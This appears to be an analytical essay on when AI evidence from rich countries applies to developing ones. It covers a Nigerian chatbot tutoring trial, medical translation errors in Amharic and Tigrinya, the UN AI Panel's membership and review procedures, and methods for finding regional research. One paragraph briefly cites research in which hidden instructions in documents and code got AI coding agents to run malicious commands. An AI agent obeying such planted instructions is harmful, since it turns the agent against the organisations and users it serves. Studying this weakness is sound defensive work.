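*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 World Bank working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, found that after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot raised pupils' test scores in Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 at nine state schools in Benin City worked in pairs at a computer, under a teacher's supervision, for twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Of the 1,328 pupils who entered a lottery for places, 657 won one. The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than the other entrants, enough to lift an average pupil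 to about the 62nd percentile. In English alone, the gain was 0.24 standard deviations. The paper cites a median effect of 0.10 in education trials across low- and middle-income countries.

There are several reasons not to apply this result to all Nigerian schools, let alone to all developing countries:

- The team chose schools that had computer labs, so the trial contains no information about schools without them.
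- About half of the eligible pupils signed up, and only 759 of those in the lottery took the final test. Pupils who had won a place were more likely to take it (64%) than those who had not (50%). The researchers checked whether this could explain the gain and found that it could not.
- Pupils with better marks and from better-off families gained more.
- The estimate falls to 0.16 if one leaves out the largest school.
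- Pupils who lost the lottery had no extra lessons. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot together with up to 18 hours of supervised English practice, and a head teacher cannot tell from it whether a human tutor would have done better.

In a World Bank review, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis and reproduced every table and figure. Readers can therefore trust the calculations, but they cannot know whether pupils in Kano or Accra would gain as much.

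Development economists faced this problem long before AI. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt compared the results of hundreds of evaluations of development programmes and found that the effects of similar programmes varied a great deal from study to study. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, and features like this explained part of the variation. In Benin City, trained monitors recorded attendance and reported problems as they arose. An education ministry that introduced the same lessons in a thousand schools might see smaller gains, even within Nigeria.

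AI's effects can also vary within a large country. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined registration records for 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more people started businesses after ChatGPT's release. The increase was concentrated in regions that already had more people with AI-related skills. A single figure for China would overstate the effect in regions with fewer such people, just as a global figure can overstate it in developing countries.

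### Performance in different languages

An AI system can work worse in one place than in another because people there speak a different language. Most languages have much less material for building AI than English does. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria, had as many models as Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France. Nigerian Pidgin had ten models for about 85 million speakers. English gained up to 50,000 new models in one year.

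The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in the number of models among languages that have at least one. Government support also seems to matter, since several small languages of Finland have many models for their size. But these counts measure how much effort developers have put into a language. Occhini and colleagues caution that a model on the site may not work well, so the counts can't replace performance tests.

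In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate on 500 medical sentences each for Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Both are low-resource languages, meaning that little machine-readable text exists in them. Native speakers and a doctor judged the translations. In Tigrinya, the system consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide", so one discharge note said that the patient was being sent home with insecticide to take by mouth. An Amharic dosage instruction left out the name of the drug. Another translation dropped a "non-", so a patient who should have kept all weight off a limb would have read the opposite.

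Across both languages, 46.6% of translated messages from doctors to patients and 38.5% of translated general health information failed to keep the original meaning. The team chose sentences that would show many kinds of error, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. In a separate pilot test, only 6% of translations into Arabic were inadequate. Rewording the English first, or translating through Arabic, fixed some errors but introduced others, and "antibiotic" was still translated as "insecticide".

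Chatbots have had similar trouble. Jessica Jue, a doctor in Seattle, ran a small test in which her hospital's interpreters translated text from ChatGPT and Google Translate back into English without seeing the original. Both systems produced nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The gap depends on the language people use rather than the country they live in. It affects a Tigrinya speaker in Seattle, one of the world's richest cities, but not a doctor in Kampala who works in English.

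Newer models may well do better, so an assessment needs to give the date and the system with any such result. Repeating the tests is also getting cheaper. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) describes a method that relies mostly on automatic checks, such as translating a text back into English and comparing it with the original. Another check counts English medical terms that the system left untranslated, since these will match the original even if the patient would not have understood them.

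The accuracy of a model's answer can depend on the country as well as the language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) proposes judging medical answers in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel, against national treatment guidelines. These specify which drug to try first and which to avoid, so the same answer about a feverish child could be right in one country and wrong in another. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, also tends to work less well in low-resource languages, because most training examples are in English.

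### When rich-country evidence is enough

Findings about what a model can do in principle generally apply in other countries without a local study. According to the UN Panel, the best models now answer about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023. A model would get the same score if someone in Lima gave it the test in English, so paying researchers in Peru to confirm this would waste money.

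Findings about software weaknesses also apply in other countries. The Panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A company in Nairobi that uses the same agents has the same weakness, even if no one has repeated the experiment in Kenya.

Waiting for local evidence also has risks. The Panel writes that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. The Nigerian tutoring sessions ended in July 2024, and the working paper came out in May 2025. That is quick for a randomised trial, but AI models had already advanced by then. If assessors refused to warn a country about a risk until someone had studied it there, the countries with the fewest researchers would get their warnings last. This is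 a strong objection to requiring local evidence in every case, and it comes from the same concern for developing countries that motivates demands for local studies.

The objection applies mainly to warnings. If Ghanaian banks follow an assessment's advice, based on American cases, to prepare for AI voice scams, and the scams never arrive, the banks lose some staff time. If Ghana's education ministry reads in an assessment that chatbots raise test scores, it may spend money on them that would have paid for textbooks. So it seems reasonable to ask for more local evidence before promising a benefit than before warning of a harm. Warnings can also do harm, though, since a government that takes one too seriously may ban a useful tool.

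Reassuring findings from rich countries need the most care when applied elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI on the earnings of Danish workers up to the end of 2024, but this offers little reassurance for India or the Philippines. Many people in both countries do office work for foreign companies, which could replace them with AI without affecting Danish workers.

### Which claims depend on place?

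The UN Panel divides the process by which AI affects the economy into five stages: the technology itself, people's access to it, its adoption in their work, its spread among companies and countries, and its economic results. Local conditions affect every stage and their effects accumulate, so claims about later stages generally depend more on place.

| Type of claim | How far it depends on place | What differs between places | Local evidence needed |
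|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do in a standard test | Little | The language of the test | Usually none |
| Weaknesses in AI software | Little | Which products people use and how often they update them | A check of which products are in use |
| Accuracy in a language or on local facts | Greatly, and by language more than by country | The amount of text in the language; national rules and guidelines | A test in each major language |
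| Gains on a well-defined task | Moderately | Workers' skills, internet access, language | A survey for re-weighting, and some local trials |
| Results in schools, clinics and small businesses | Greatly | Staff, equipment and who takes part | Local trials |
| Effects on jobs and wages | Greatly | Informal work, types of job, labour law | Several years of local data |
| Losses from scams and manipulation | Greatly | Payment systems, languages, public awareness | Reports of local incidents |
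| How many people use AI | Completely | Income, internet access, language | A national survey |

The ratings are a rough guide, and some findings don't fit the pattern, such as the similar results for customer-support agents in the Philippines and China.

Many statements in assessments combine a claim about what models can do with a claim about the people affected. "AI makes fraud easier" is partly about models' ability to write a convincing message in seconds, which they can do in any language they handle well. It is also partly about victims, whose losses depend on how they pay. The UN Panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language, which safeguards designed for other places may not catch.

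Assessors could split such statements and support each half separately. On jobs, they could first write that current models can do many of the tasks of junior office staff, which is true wherever those staff work in a language the models handle well. They could then write that employers in the United States have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. A reader in Jakarta would know that the first statement probably applies to Indonesia and that the second still needs checking there.

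## Do authors and reviewers from developing countries change an assessment?

Authors and reviewers from developing countries probably change which subjects and studies an assessment covers. They may also change its conclusions, but this is much less certain, because no study appears to have separated the effect of authors' origins from the many other differences between reports.

Authors and reviewers from developing countries probably do change an assessment somewhat, because assessors need to know something about a place to tell which parts of a statement depend on it. An economist who has worked in Dhaka is likely to ask whether a finding about employees holds for people who have no employer, while a colleague in Boston may not think to ask. Nationality is only a rough guide to what someone knows, however.

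### Who writes the assessments?

Based on the biographies on the UN Panel's *Panel Members* page, 17 of its 40 members are nationals of low- or middle-income countries, and eight of them are African. This count leaves out Chile, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which are high-income countries but belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Counting nationals of the G77 and China instead gives 19 members. That may be the basis for "nearly half" in the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a diplomats' meeting.

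The number falls if one counts where the 17 work:

| Nationality | Members | Post in a developing country | Post in a rich country | Location not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Asian, including Türkiye and Iran | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin American | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Only three of the eight African members clearly work in Africa, and one of them, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The five with posts in rich countries work at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States.

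Members who move abroad don't necessarily lose touch with their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But being from a country doesn't make someone an expert on its clinics or labour market. Adji Bousso Dieng, who is Senegalese, works at Princeton on AI in the natural sciences, which has little to do with Senegal's labour market.

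Academic discipline may matter as much as nationality. Most of the Panel's members are computer scientists, and only one biography, that of Leslie Teo of Singapore, mentions work as an economist. The Panel has no member from Indonesia or Bangladesh. A labour economist from either country would probably have added more to the evidence on jobs than another computer scientist.

People outside the UN Panel also helped write the Preliminary Report. The Panel lists three editing and drafting staff from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content. Mila, which Bengio founded and which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community also contributed.

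The Safety Report's writers are harder to count because it lists their institutions rather than their nationalities. More is known about its advisers. The UK government (2024) described the first advisory panel as made up of 30 countries, including nominees from those invited to Bletchley Park, plus representatives of the European Union and the United Nations. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration, ten were low- or middle-income, including three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). Developing countries therefore had roughly a third of the advisers.

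### The IPCC's experience

The IPCC has been trying to broaden its authorship for decades. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that nearly half of the world's countries had no author in the IPCC's first two decades. By the IPCC's count, developing countries and "economies in transition" (mostly former communist countries) supplied 37% of the authors and review editors for the fifth assessment report and 44% for the sixth. About half of the 664 experts the IPCC chose in 2025 for the seventh report come from these countries.

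The IPCC's leadership is formally balanced between developed and developing countries. Each of its three working groups has one co-chair from each, and many chapters have a similar pair of lead authors.

*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) concluded that recruiting authors from more countries might bring in fewer new viewpoints than people had assumed. The study traced where authors who worked on the fifth report's volume on cutting emissions had studied and with whom they had published. Their careers varied less than their nationalities. Institutions in the United States and Britain dominated their training, and a small group regularly wrote papers together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and the humanities hardly featured.

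The same could be true of the UN Panel. Only two of the 17 biographies say where the member earned a doctorate, one at Tulane University in the United States and the other at University College London. But Corbera and colleagues studied careers, not the text of the report. Two economists with the same doctoral supervisor may disagree about fuel subsidies if one of them has since spent 20 years in Lagos.

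### Does an author's origin change the text?

Comparing IPCC chapters that have many authors from developing countries with those that have few is a misleading way to test whether such authors increase citations of research from those countries, because a chapter's topic can affect both. In the volume on the impacts of climate change, for example, the chapter on Africa has many African authors and cites many African studies because it is about Africa. Comparing successive reports has a similar problem. The share of authors from developing countries has risen, but so has the amount of research that those countries publish, so later reports would cite more of it even if the authors had stayed the same.

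The UN Panel's Preliminary Report offers only clues. Of the 229 references checked, out of 386 in total (numbers 1 to 39, 89 to 193 and 302 to 386), 11 name a Panel member among the authors. Members from Canada, Germany, Britain and Australia wrote ten of these. The other is the Kenyan study by Bilal Mateen, who is Pakistani. Experts naturally cite work they know well, including their own. If this is one way papers enter the report, members who have published more will bring in more papers, and most of those members come from rich countries.

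Of the same 229 references, two have Russian titles and one has a French title. None is in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Chinese, although the Panel has members from Chile, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt and China. Appointing members who can read research in these languages apparently did not bring much of it into the report.

The two Russian references describe AI models from the Russian companies Sber and Yandex. Panel member Andrei Neznamov works at Sberbank, Sber's parent bank, and may have suggested these sources and the article about Sber's health assistant. But the passage on open models also mentions models from the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and South Korea. All of these countries have a Panel member, and all have an AI industry, which would explain both why they have a member and why their models are mentioned.

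When the Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Maria Ressa said that the members had debated how to balance risks and opportunities, and that those from the global South had a strong voice in looking for opportunities. The source is an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). If she is right, the members' origins affected the report's emphasis. But this is one participant's impression, and she had an interest in presenting the Panel as representative.

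The outside critique *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) says that the Panel's report gives most prominence to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and much less to the everyday harms of existing systems. It notes, without accusing anyone of bias, that these priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. It criticizes the Panel for not explaining how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the Panel's membership.

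The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after each report, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could check how often the authors changed a sentence or added a study in response to comments from reviewers in developing countries. They could then compare that rate with the rate for similar comments from reviewers in rich countries. The test would miss anything the authors settled among themselves before the first draft. The UN Panel has published no drafts or comments, so nobody outside it could run this test for AI.

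### What limits members after their appointment?

A seat on the Panel is less useful to a member who has no time for the work. Members chose among seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. Bengio reported in June that most members had two or three meetings a week: one with their working group, one with the whole Panel and, for some, one with a smaller editorial group. Members could also attend other groups' meetings and read their drafts. Ressa said that every member had spent much more time on the work than expected.

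Members did this work alongside their normal jobs. A research director at a large company or a professor with few classes can probably make room for three meetings a week, but a lecturer who teaches several large courses would find it much harder. The meetings were open to all, but the editorial group took volunteers and handled urgent decisions about the text, so members with more free time may have had more influence over the final wording.

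Meeting hours are also a burden, but more for members in East Asia and Australia, rich and poor alike, than for Africans. If the Panel met online at 3 p.m. London time in May, a time that suits Europe and Africa, it would be 10 a.m. in Santiago, 5 p.m. in Kampala, 7.30 p.m. in Chennai, 10 p.m. in Manila and Beijing, and midnight in Sydney. Alternating between two meeting times would share the inconvenience at no cost.

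Language affects who speaks up as well as who can read the sources. In *Climate for women in climate science* (2018), Gay-Antaki and Liverman surveyed and interviewed women who had written for the IPCC. Many felt that gender was only one barrier to taking part, and some pointed to nationality, race or their command of English. In a fast online discussion of a disputed sentence, a native speaker can suggest new wording before others finish writing theirs. Poor access to journals can also slow members down.

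Meeting in person helps with several of these problems, but it costs money. At its one retreat, in Madrid in April 2026, the Panel agreed on the report's structure and created the editorial group. Bengio called such meetings vital and asked governments to keep paying for them.

Travel support for experts from developing countries can be fragile. The IPCC pays for it from a trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions. In July 2025 the IPCC secretariat wrote to member countries asking for more contributions. It had already cut some staff travel, scheduled meetings back to back and frozen a vacant post. If such a fund runs short, authors from developing countries may have to stay at home, while those from rich countries can often use their own grants.

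### What did developing countries ask for in June 2026?

The June briefing was governments' first chance to question the co-chairs in the General Assembly. Many delegations from developing countries repeated general points about the "AI divide", but several made specific requests about evidence.

| Who asked | Request or question | Co-chairs' response at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | Concrete recommendations on access to technology, finance and technology transfer | The Panel does not make recommendations |
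| G77 and China | How the Panel will include regional perspectives and local context while staying impartial | Balanced membership, collective drafting and continued contact with every region |
| India | Equal attention to opportunities | Members had debated this at length |
| Pakistan | Attention to local contexts and linguistic diversity | The report devotes significant attention to languages |
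| Indonesia | More work with researchers from the global South and more regional case studies | No specific answer, though Bengio had said the Panel might create a way to consult outside experts |
| Uganda | Use of African datasets and scientific expertise | No specific answer |
| Ethiopia | What gaps in method the Panel met and how it handled them | No specific answer |
| Bangladesh | How the Panel will treat job losses in garments, freelancing and outsourced services | General remarks on automation |

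The European Union asked how the Panel captures evidence on AI's impacts in developing countries "where data is scarcer". The co-chairs did not answer directly, but they had limited time and invited written questions, so they may have replied later. Indonesia, Uganda and Ethiopia also asked, in different ways, how the Panel finds and weighs evidence from poorly studied places. The Preliminary Report, which came out 12 days later, did not explain this either.

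Some governments also told the Panel what evidence they had. Saint Kitts and Nevis, speaking for 14 Caribbean states, described a regional AI policy roadmap that UNESCO had prepared with more than 1,000 institutions, and a December 2025 report by a Caribbean task force. The Panel could then have asked for both documents.

Governments made requests that can conflict. The G77 asked for actionable recommendations, but India, a G77 member, warned the Panel against prescribing policy. Bengio said the Panel would quickly become politicised if it made recommendations.

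Governments' comments may have influenced the topic of a later brief. In July the Panel listed possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Capacity-building was not on the list, but many developing countries had raised it in June, and it became the subject of the November brief. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), this was the Panel's second brief and came out just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados co-hosted with the UN. The Panel found that countries can adapt openly available language models at modest cost with rented computing power and local data. The timing suggests that governments can influence which topics the Panel covers without controlling its conclusions.

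### Who checks the draft?

The IPCC uses three kinds of outside review, and each could bring in knowledge that the authors lack.

Open expert review comes first. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can comment on a draft, and the authors must respond to every comment. The volume on physical climate science in the sixth report drew more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments. A hydrologist in Bolivia can point out a missing study without having been chosen as an author. But reviewers choose themselves, and people with time, good English and an employer who values the work are more likely to take part, so open review can repeat the imbalance among the authors.

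**Governments** then review a second draft. Ministries may know of surveys and evaluations that no journal has published, and a small country with no author on the assessment can still comment. But a ministry that has spent heavily on a school chatbot has a reason to object to a finding that such chatbots don't work.

**Line-by-line approval** comes last and covers only the summary for policymakers. Governments that have approved a text find it harder to reject later, but they can also remove information about developing countries during approval. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) describes how, in 2014, governments left figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of a summary because they could not agree on them. Some middle-income countries feared that such groupings could become a basis for new obligations. The figures stayed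 in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Large delegations also have an advantage in approval sessions, which can run through the night. A delegation of ten can follow every side meeting, which is impossible for a single delegate.

The UN Panel used none of these procedures for its Preliminary Report. Instead, the members checked one another's work. Each member could then approve the report or record a disagreement in it, but nobody could veto what the majority supported. No member recorded a disagreement.

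Ressa told governments that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. This protects readers from weak claims, but it may work against findings from developing countries. If only two studies exist on AI in Ugandan clinics, a sceptical member can reasonably ask for more evidence, and the simplest compromise is to leave the finding out. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the Panel show disagreements and state how strong the evidence is for each position. A member who knows Ugandan clinics could then keep the finding in the report, with its limits stated.

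The main argument against copying the IPCC is that its assessment cycles take six to seven years, while the Panel has to report every year. But open expert review can be quick. The Panel could publish a draft, take comments from experts and governments for four weeks, and publish its replies, without giving anyone a veto. Drawing on other scientific panels, participants in the UN Foundation's meeting similarly recommended a small core writing team, broad but structured expert input and clear rules for handling comments.

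### Independence from governments, companies and donors

Independence and inclusion came into conflict when governments designed the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted a limited role for governments in guiding the Panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Countries of the global North strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel. The final resolution left the Panel's working methods largely undefined. In the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval.

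Both sides had reasonable worries. Governments can pressure scientists, as the 2014 episode suggests. But a country with few well-known researchers has little influence over a body that consults only its own members, and a formal role for governments would have given that country at least some.

Governments agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The biographies suggest that these four work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The Microsoft employee is Tadesse, so a rule against such members would also have removed one of the three Africans who clearly work in Africa. Where companies run some of the best-equipped laboratories, excluding their staff can make a panel more independent but leave it with fewer members who work in the region.

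Donors are a separate concern. No developing country is on the Panel's list of donors. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel named these donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it published no declarations of members' interests. They say this is not evidence that anyone captured the Panel. They propose publishing both, setting up a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooling contributions so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.)

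Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and Ressa said in June that these disclosures are continuous, but the public cannot read them. The EU's scientific panel on AI is more transparent, because the public can download its experts' declarations of interest from the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper raised the matter. These ties do not show that a donor changed a finding, but they give governments that already distrust the Panel a reason to dismiss its findings. Published declarations would have let readers judge the ties for themselves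 from the start.

### Does regional balance cost expertise?

One objection to choosing authors partly by region is that some of the best-qualified people will be left out. For some subjects, this is a real loss. Few researchers outside a handful of countries have tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Uganda's delegate told the Assembly that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate such systems. If a team has three places for experts on loss of control over AI, filling one by region could weaken the chapter.

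Choosing members by region probably reduces the ability of the Panel as a whole only slightly. About 65 people applied for each place. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. With so many applicants, the selectors could probably fill most places several times over with people of similar ability, then choose among them by region.

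The objection also assumes that expertise is the same everywhere. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. Leslie Teo leads the development of a language model for South-East Asia. They are likely to know more than most leading researchers in California about whether AI works in isiZulu or Indonesian. A computer scientist who can't read Tigrinya would have missed the "insecticide" error.

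Local knowledge has limits, however. A member from Uganda has no special insight into Senegal, and 40 people cannot cover more than 130 developing countries. It therefore makes sense to choose authors for their knowledge of the claims they will assess. The best security researchers should write a chapter on hidden instructions in software, wherever they live, but a chapter on mobile-money fraud needs someone who has studied it in East Africa. If no Panel member has, the Panel can ask an outside expert to read the draft.

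## How can an assessment find research that the main databases miss?

An assessment team can find much of this research by searching regional indexes in local languages, following citations and asking people who know the field in each region. Review teams in medicine and environmental science have done this for decades. They plan their searches and publish what they did, so outsiders can see which sources they didn't search. A single outside expert can also point out missing studies, but will know some countries and journals better than others. A planned search depends less on whom the team knows.

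### A search for studies of AI in public benefits

Suppose an assessment team wants to know how AI affects people who claim public benefits in developing countries. Governments use software to choose who receives cash or food, look for fraud and answer claimants' questions.

The team first has to decide what counts as AI. Many governments rank households with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a family's income from facts such as its roofing material and number of children. If the team includes these formulas, it will find a large literature going back decades. If it excludes them, it may miss systems that do the same job with slightly newer statistics. Either choice is defensible, but the team should make it before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to pick the definition that includes the studies it likes.

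Next, the team lists the places and languages to cover. It can start from systems it already knows. The Indian state of Telangana uses Samagra Vedika, which links government records to assess whether a household qualifies for benefits. Colombia ranks households with Sisbén. During the pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used machine learning on mobile-phone records to choose who received emergency cash. English, Spanish and French would cover these three. The team should also name the languages it leaves out, such as Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese, because readers will otherwise assume that it searched them and found nothing.

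The search terms might look like this, where an asterisk stands for any ending:

| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", algorithm* | "inteligencia artificial", "aprendizaje automático", algoritm*, algorítm* | "intelligence artificielle", "apprentissage automatique", algorithm* |
| Benefits | "social protection", "cash transfer*", welfare | "protección social", "transferencias monetarias", subsidio* | "protection sociale", "transferts monétaires", "aide sociale" |
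| Purpose | targeting, eligibility, fraud | focalización, elegibilidad, fraude | ciblage, éligibilité, fraude |
| Named systems | "Samagra Vedika" | Sisbén | Novissi |

A study should match at least one term from each of the first two rows. In Spanish, the basic search would be:

`("inteligencia artificial" OR "aprendizaje automático" OR algoritm* OR algorítm*) AND ("protección social" OR "transferencias monetarias" OR subsidio*)`

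Adding the third row would remove many irrelevant results but also some relevant ones, so it is best kept for indexes that return thousands of records. The team should search for the named systems separately, because a Colombian paper on Sisbén may never use the words "artificial intelligence", and a search for "social protection" may not match its title.

Search terms in each language should come from someone who works on the subject in that language. Latin American officials call targeting "focalización", which a general dictionary may not suggest. Authors writing in Spanish or French often use the English phrase "machine learning", so all three searches should include it.

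The team then runs the searches in a large index such as OpenAlex and in regional sources:

| Source | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SciELO | Open-access journals, mostly from Latin America | Few conference papers |
| African Journals Online | Journals published in Africa | Only the journals that have joined |
| CNKI | Chinese journals, theses and conference papers | Restricted access from abroad |
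| Indian Citation Index | Indian journals | Needs a subscription |
| Shodhganga | Indian doctoral theses | Long documents that take time to check |
| Garuda | Indonesian journals | Mostly in Indonesian |
| AfricaNLP | Workshop papers on African language technology | Little on other uses of AI |

The best sources to search depend on the question. AfricaNLP would be one of the first places to look for tests of a chatbot in Kinyarwanda, but it probably has little on cash transfers. CNKI restricted foreign access to theses and conference papers in 2023, so a colleague in China may have to search those.

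Before going further, the team can test its search on studies it already knows. If experts supply ten relevant papers and the search finds only six, the team can often use the other four to identify which search term or index is missing.

The team then follows citations, reading the bibliography of each relevant study and looking up later papers that cite it. The lookup works less well for small journals, because indexes often have incomplete records of what those journals' articles cite. Reading bibliographies doesn't require an index, and a thesis from Bogotá may list 30 local reports that no database holds.

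The team should also write to researchers, officials and campaigners in each region. A specific request works better than a general one. "Which evaluations of Novissi have you read, and who else should we ask?" takes five minutes to answer, while "Do you have any comments on AI and social protection?" could take a day.

Two people then screen the results separately, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and settle their disagreements. At least one of them must be able to read the language the studies are written in. They record a reason for each study they exclude at the full-text stage. Deciding how far to trust the remaining studies, especially those that have not been peer reviewed, is a separate task.

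Finally, the team publishes its search log. One entry might give the index (SciELO), the date, the exact search, the number of results (143) and the number kept (9). PRISMA-S, a checklist that librarians and review specialists published in 2021, sets out what such a log should contain. The log also saves work on an annual assessment, because the team can repeat the same searches for the latest 12 months instead of starting again.

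A full search for every sentence in a broad assessment would take far too long. Full searches make most sense for findings that depend heavily on place and that governments are likely to act on.

### How many studies did the search miss?

The overlap between two searches gives a rough answer. Suppose the first search finds 60 relevant studies and the second finds 40, with 12 in common. Together they find 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different studies.

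Of the 40 studies in the second search, the first had found 12, or 30%. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the relevant studies, the first search found about 30% of the total. Its 60 studies are then 30% of 200:

`estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200`

About 112 studies are therefore still missing. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks.

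The estimate is imprecise because only 12 studies were in common. Nine studies in common would have given a total of 267, and 15 would have given 160. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives 191, with a 95% confidence interval from about 117 to 265.

A bigger problem is that the two searches have to be independent, meaning that a study found by one is as likely as any other study to be found by the second. A global index and a regional one rarely meet this condition because they cover different literatures. They have few studies in common even if each has found most of its own. The formula gives a higher estimate of missing studies when the overlap is smaller, so the estimate comes out too high.

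For example, suppose there are really 125 relevant studies, 75 in international journals and 50 in regional ones:

| | International journals | Regional journals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that exist | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Found by the first search | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Found by the second search | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Found by both | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The formula still gives 200, which is 60% too high. Only 37 studies are missing, not 112.

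Estimating each literature separately solves this. For international journals, the estimate is 60 × 15 / 12 = 75, which is correct. For regional journals, the first search found nothing, so the team needs another source. If local experts independently name 20 regional studies, ten of which the second search also found, the estimate is 25 × 20 / 10 = 50. The two estimates add up to 125.

The estimate can also be too low. Scopus and Web of Science both favour established journals, so searches of the two will share many studies, which lowers the estimate. The overlap also can't reveal documents that neither database could have included, such as some ministry reports. An assessment should therefore give the estimate as a range and say which kinds of document it leaves out.

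### Machine-assisted maps of large literatures

Some subjects, such as the observed effects of climate change, have too many studies for people to read. For *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021) searched the main commercial indexes for research on these effects and classified more than 2,000 abstracts by hand. They used these examples to train BERT, an early language model, to classify the rest. Other software picked out place names so that the team could map the studies.

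One estimate, based on a model that classified abstracts, put the number of publications documenting effects of climate change at 102,160, though the true number could have been between about 65,000 and 164,000. The range is wide because many abstracts were borderline and the model could not classify them reliably.

The team then compared the map of studies with a map of where human activity had changed temperature or rainfall. These changes had occurred across 80% of the world's land, where 85% of people live. Strong evidence of the resulting effects was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. In low-income countries, 23% of people lived in places where the climate had changed but there were few studies of the effects, compared with 3% in high-income countries.

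The second map was useful because weather records helped to show whether a blank area on the map of studies meant that nothing had happened there or that nobody had looked. AI assessors have no equivalent global records, but they could compare the number of studies with the number of AI users, or with a list of governments that use AI in their benefits systems. The list would help them find countries that have a national system but no evaluations of it.

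The gap that Callaghan and colleagues found may partly reflect studies missing from the indexes, since their method could classify only indexed studies. Software that reads only abstracts can also miss a study's location. The well-known study of mainly Philippine customer-support agents, for example, names no country in its abstract.

### Evidence gap maps

An evidence gap map is a table of topics against places or outcomes that shows how many studies fall in each cell. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and reviews research on development programmes, has made many of them. Its maps usually plot types of programme against outcomes and use colour to show how reliable the existing reviews are.

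For the 88 studies in the benefits example, a map could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Use of AI | Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa | South Asia | Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who receives benefits | 21 | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Detecting fraud | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Answering claimants' questions | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

An assessor could see that a general statement about fraud detection in developing countries would be based almost entirely on evidence from Latin America and South Asia, and a funder that one more study of fraud detection in Africa would double the evidence there.

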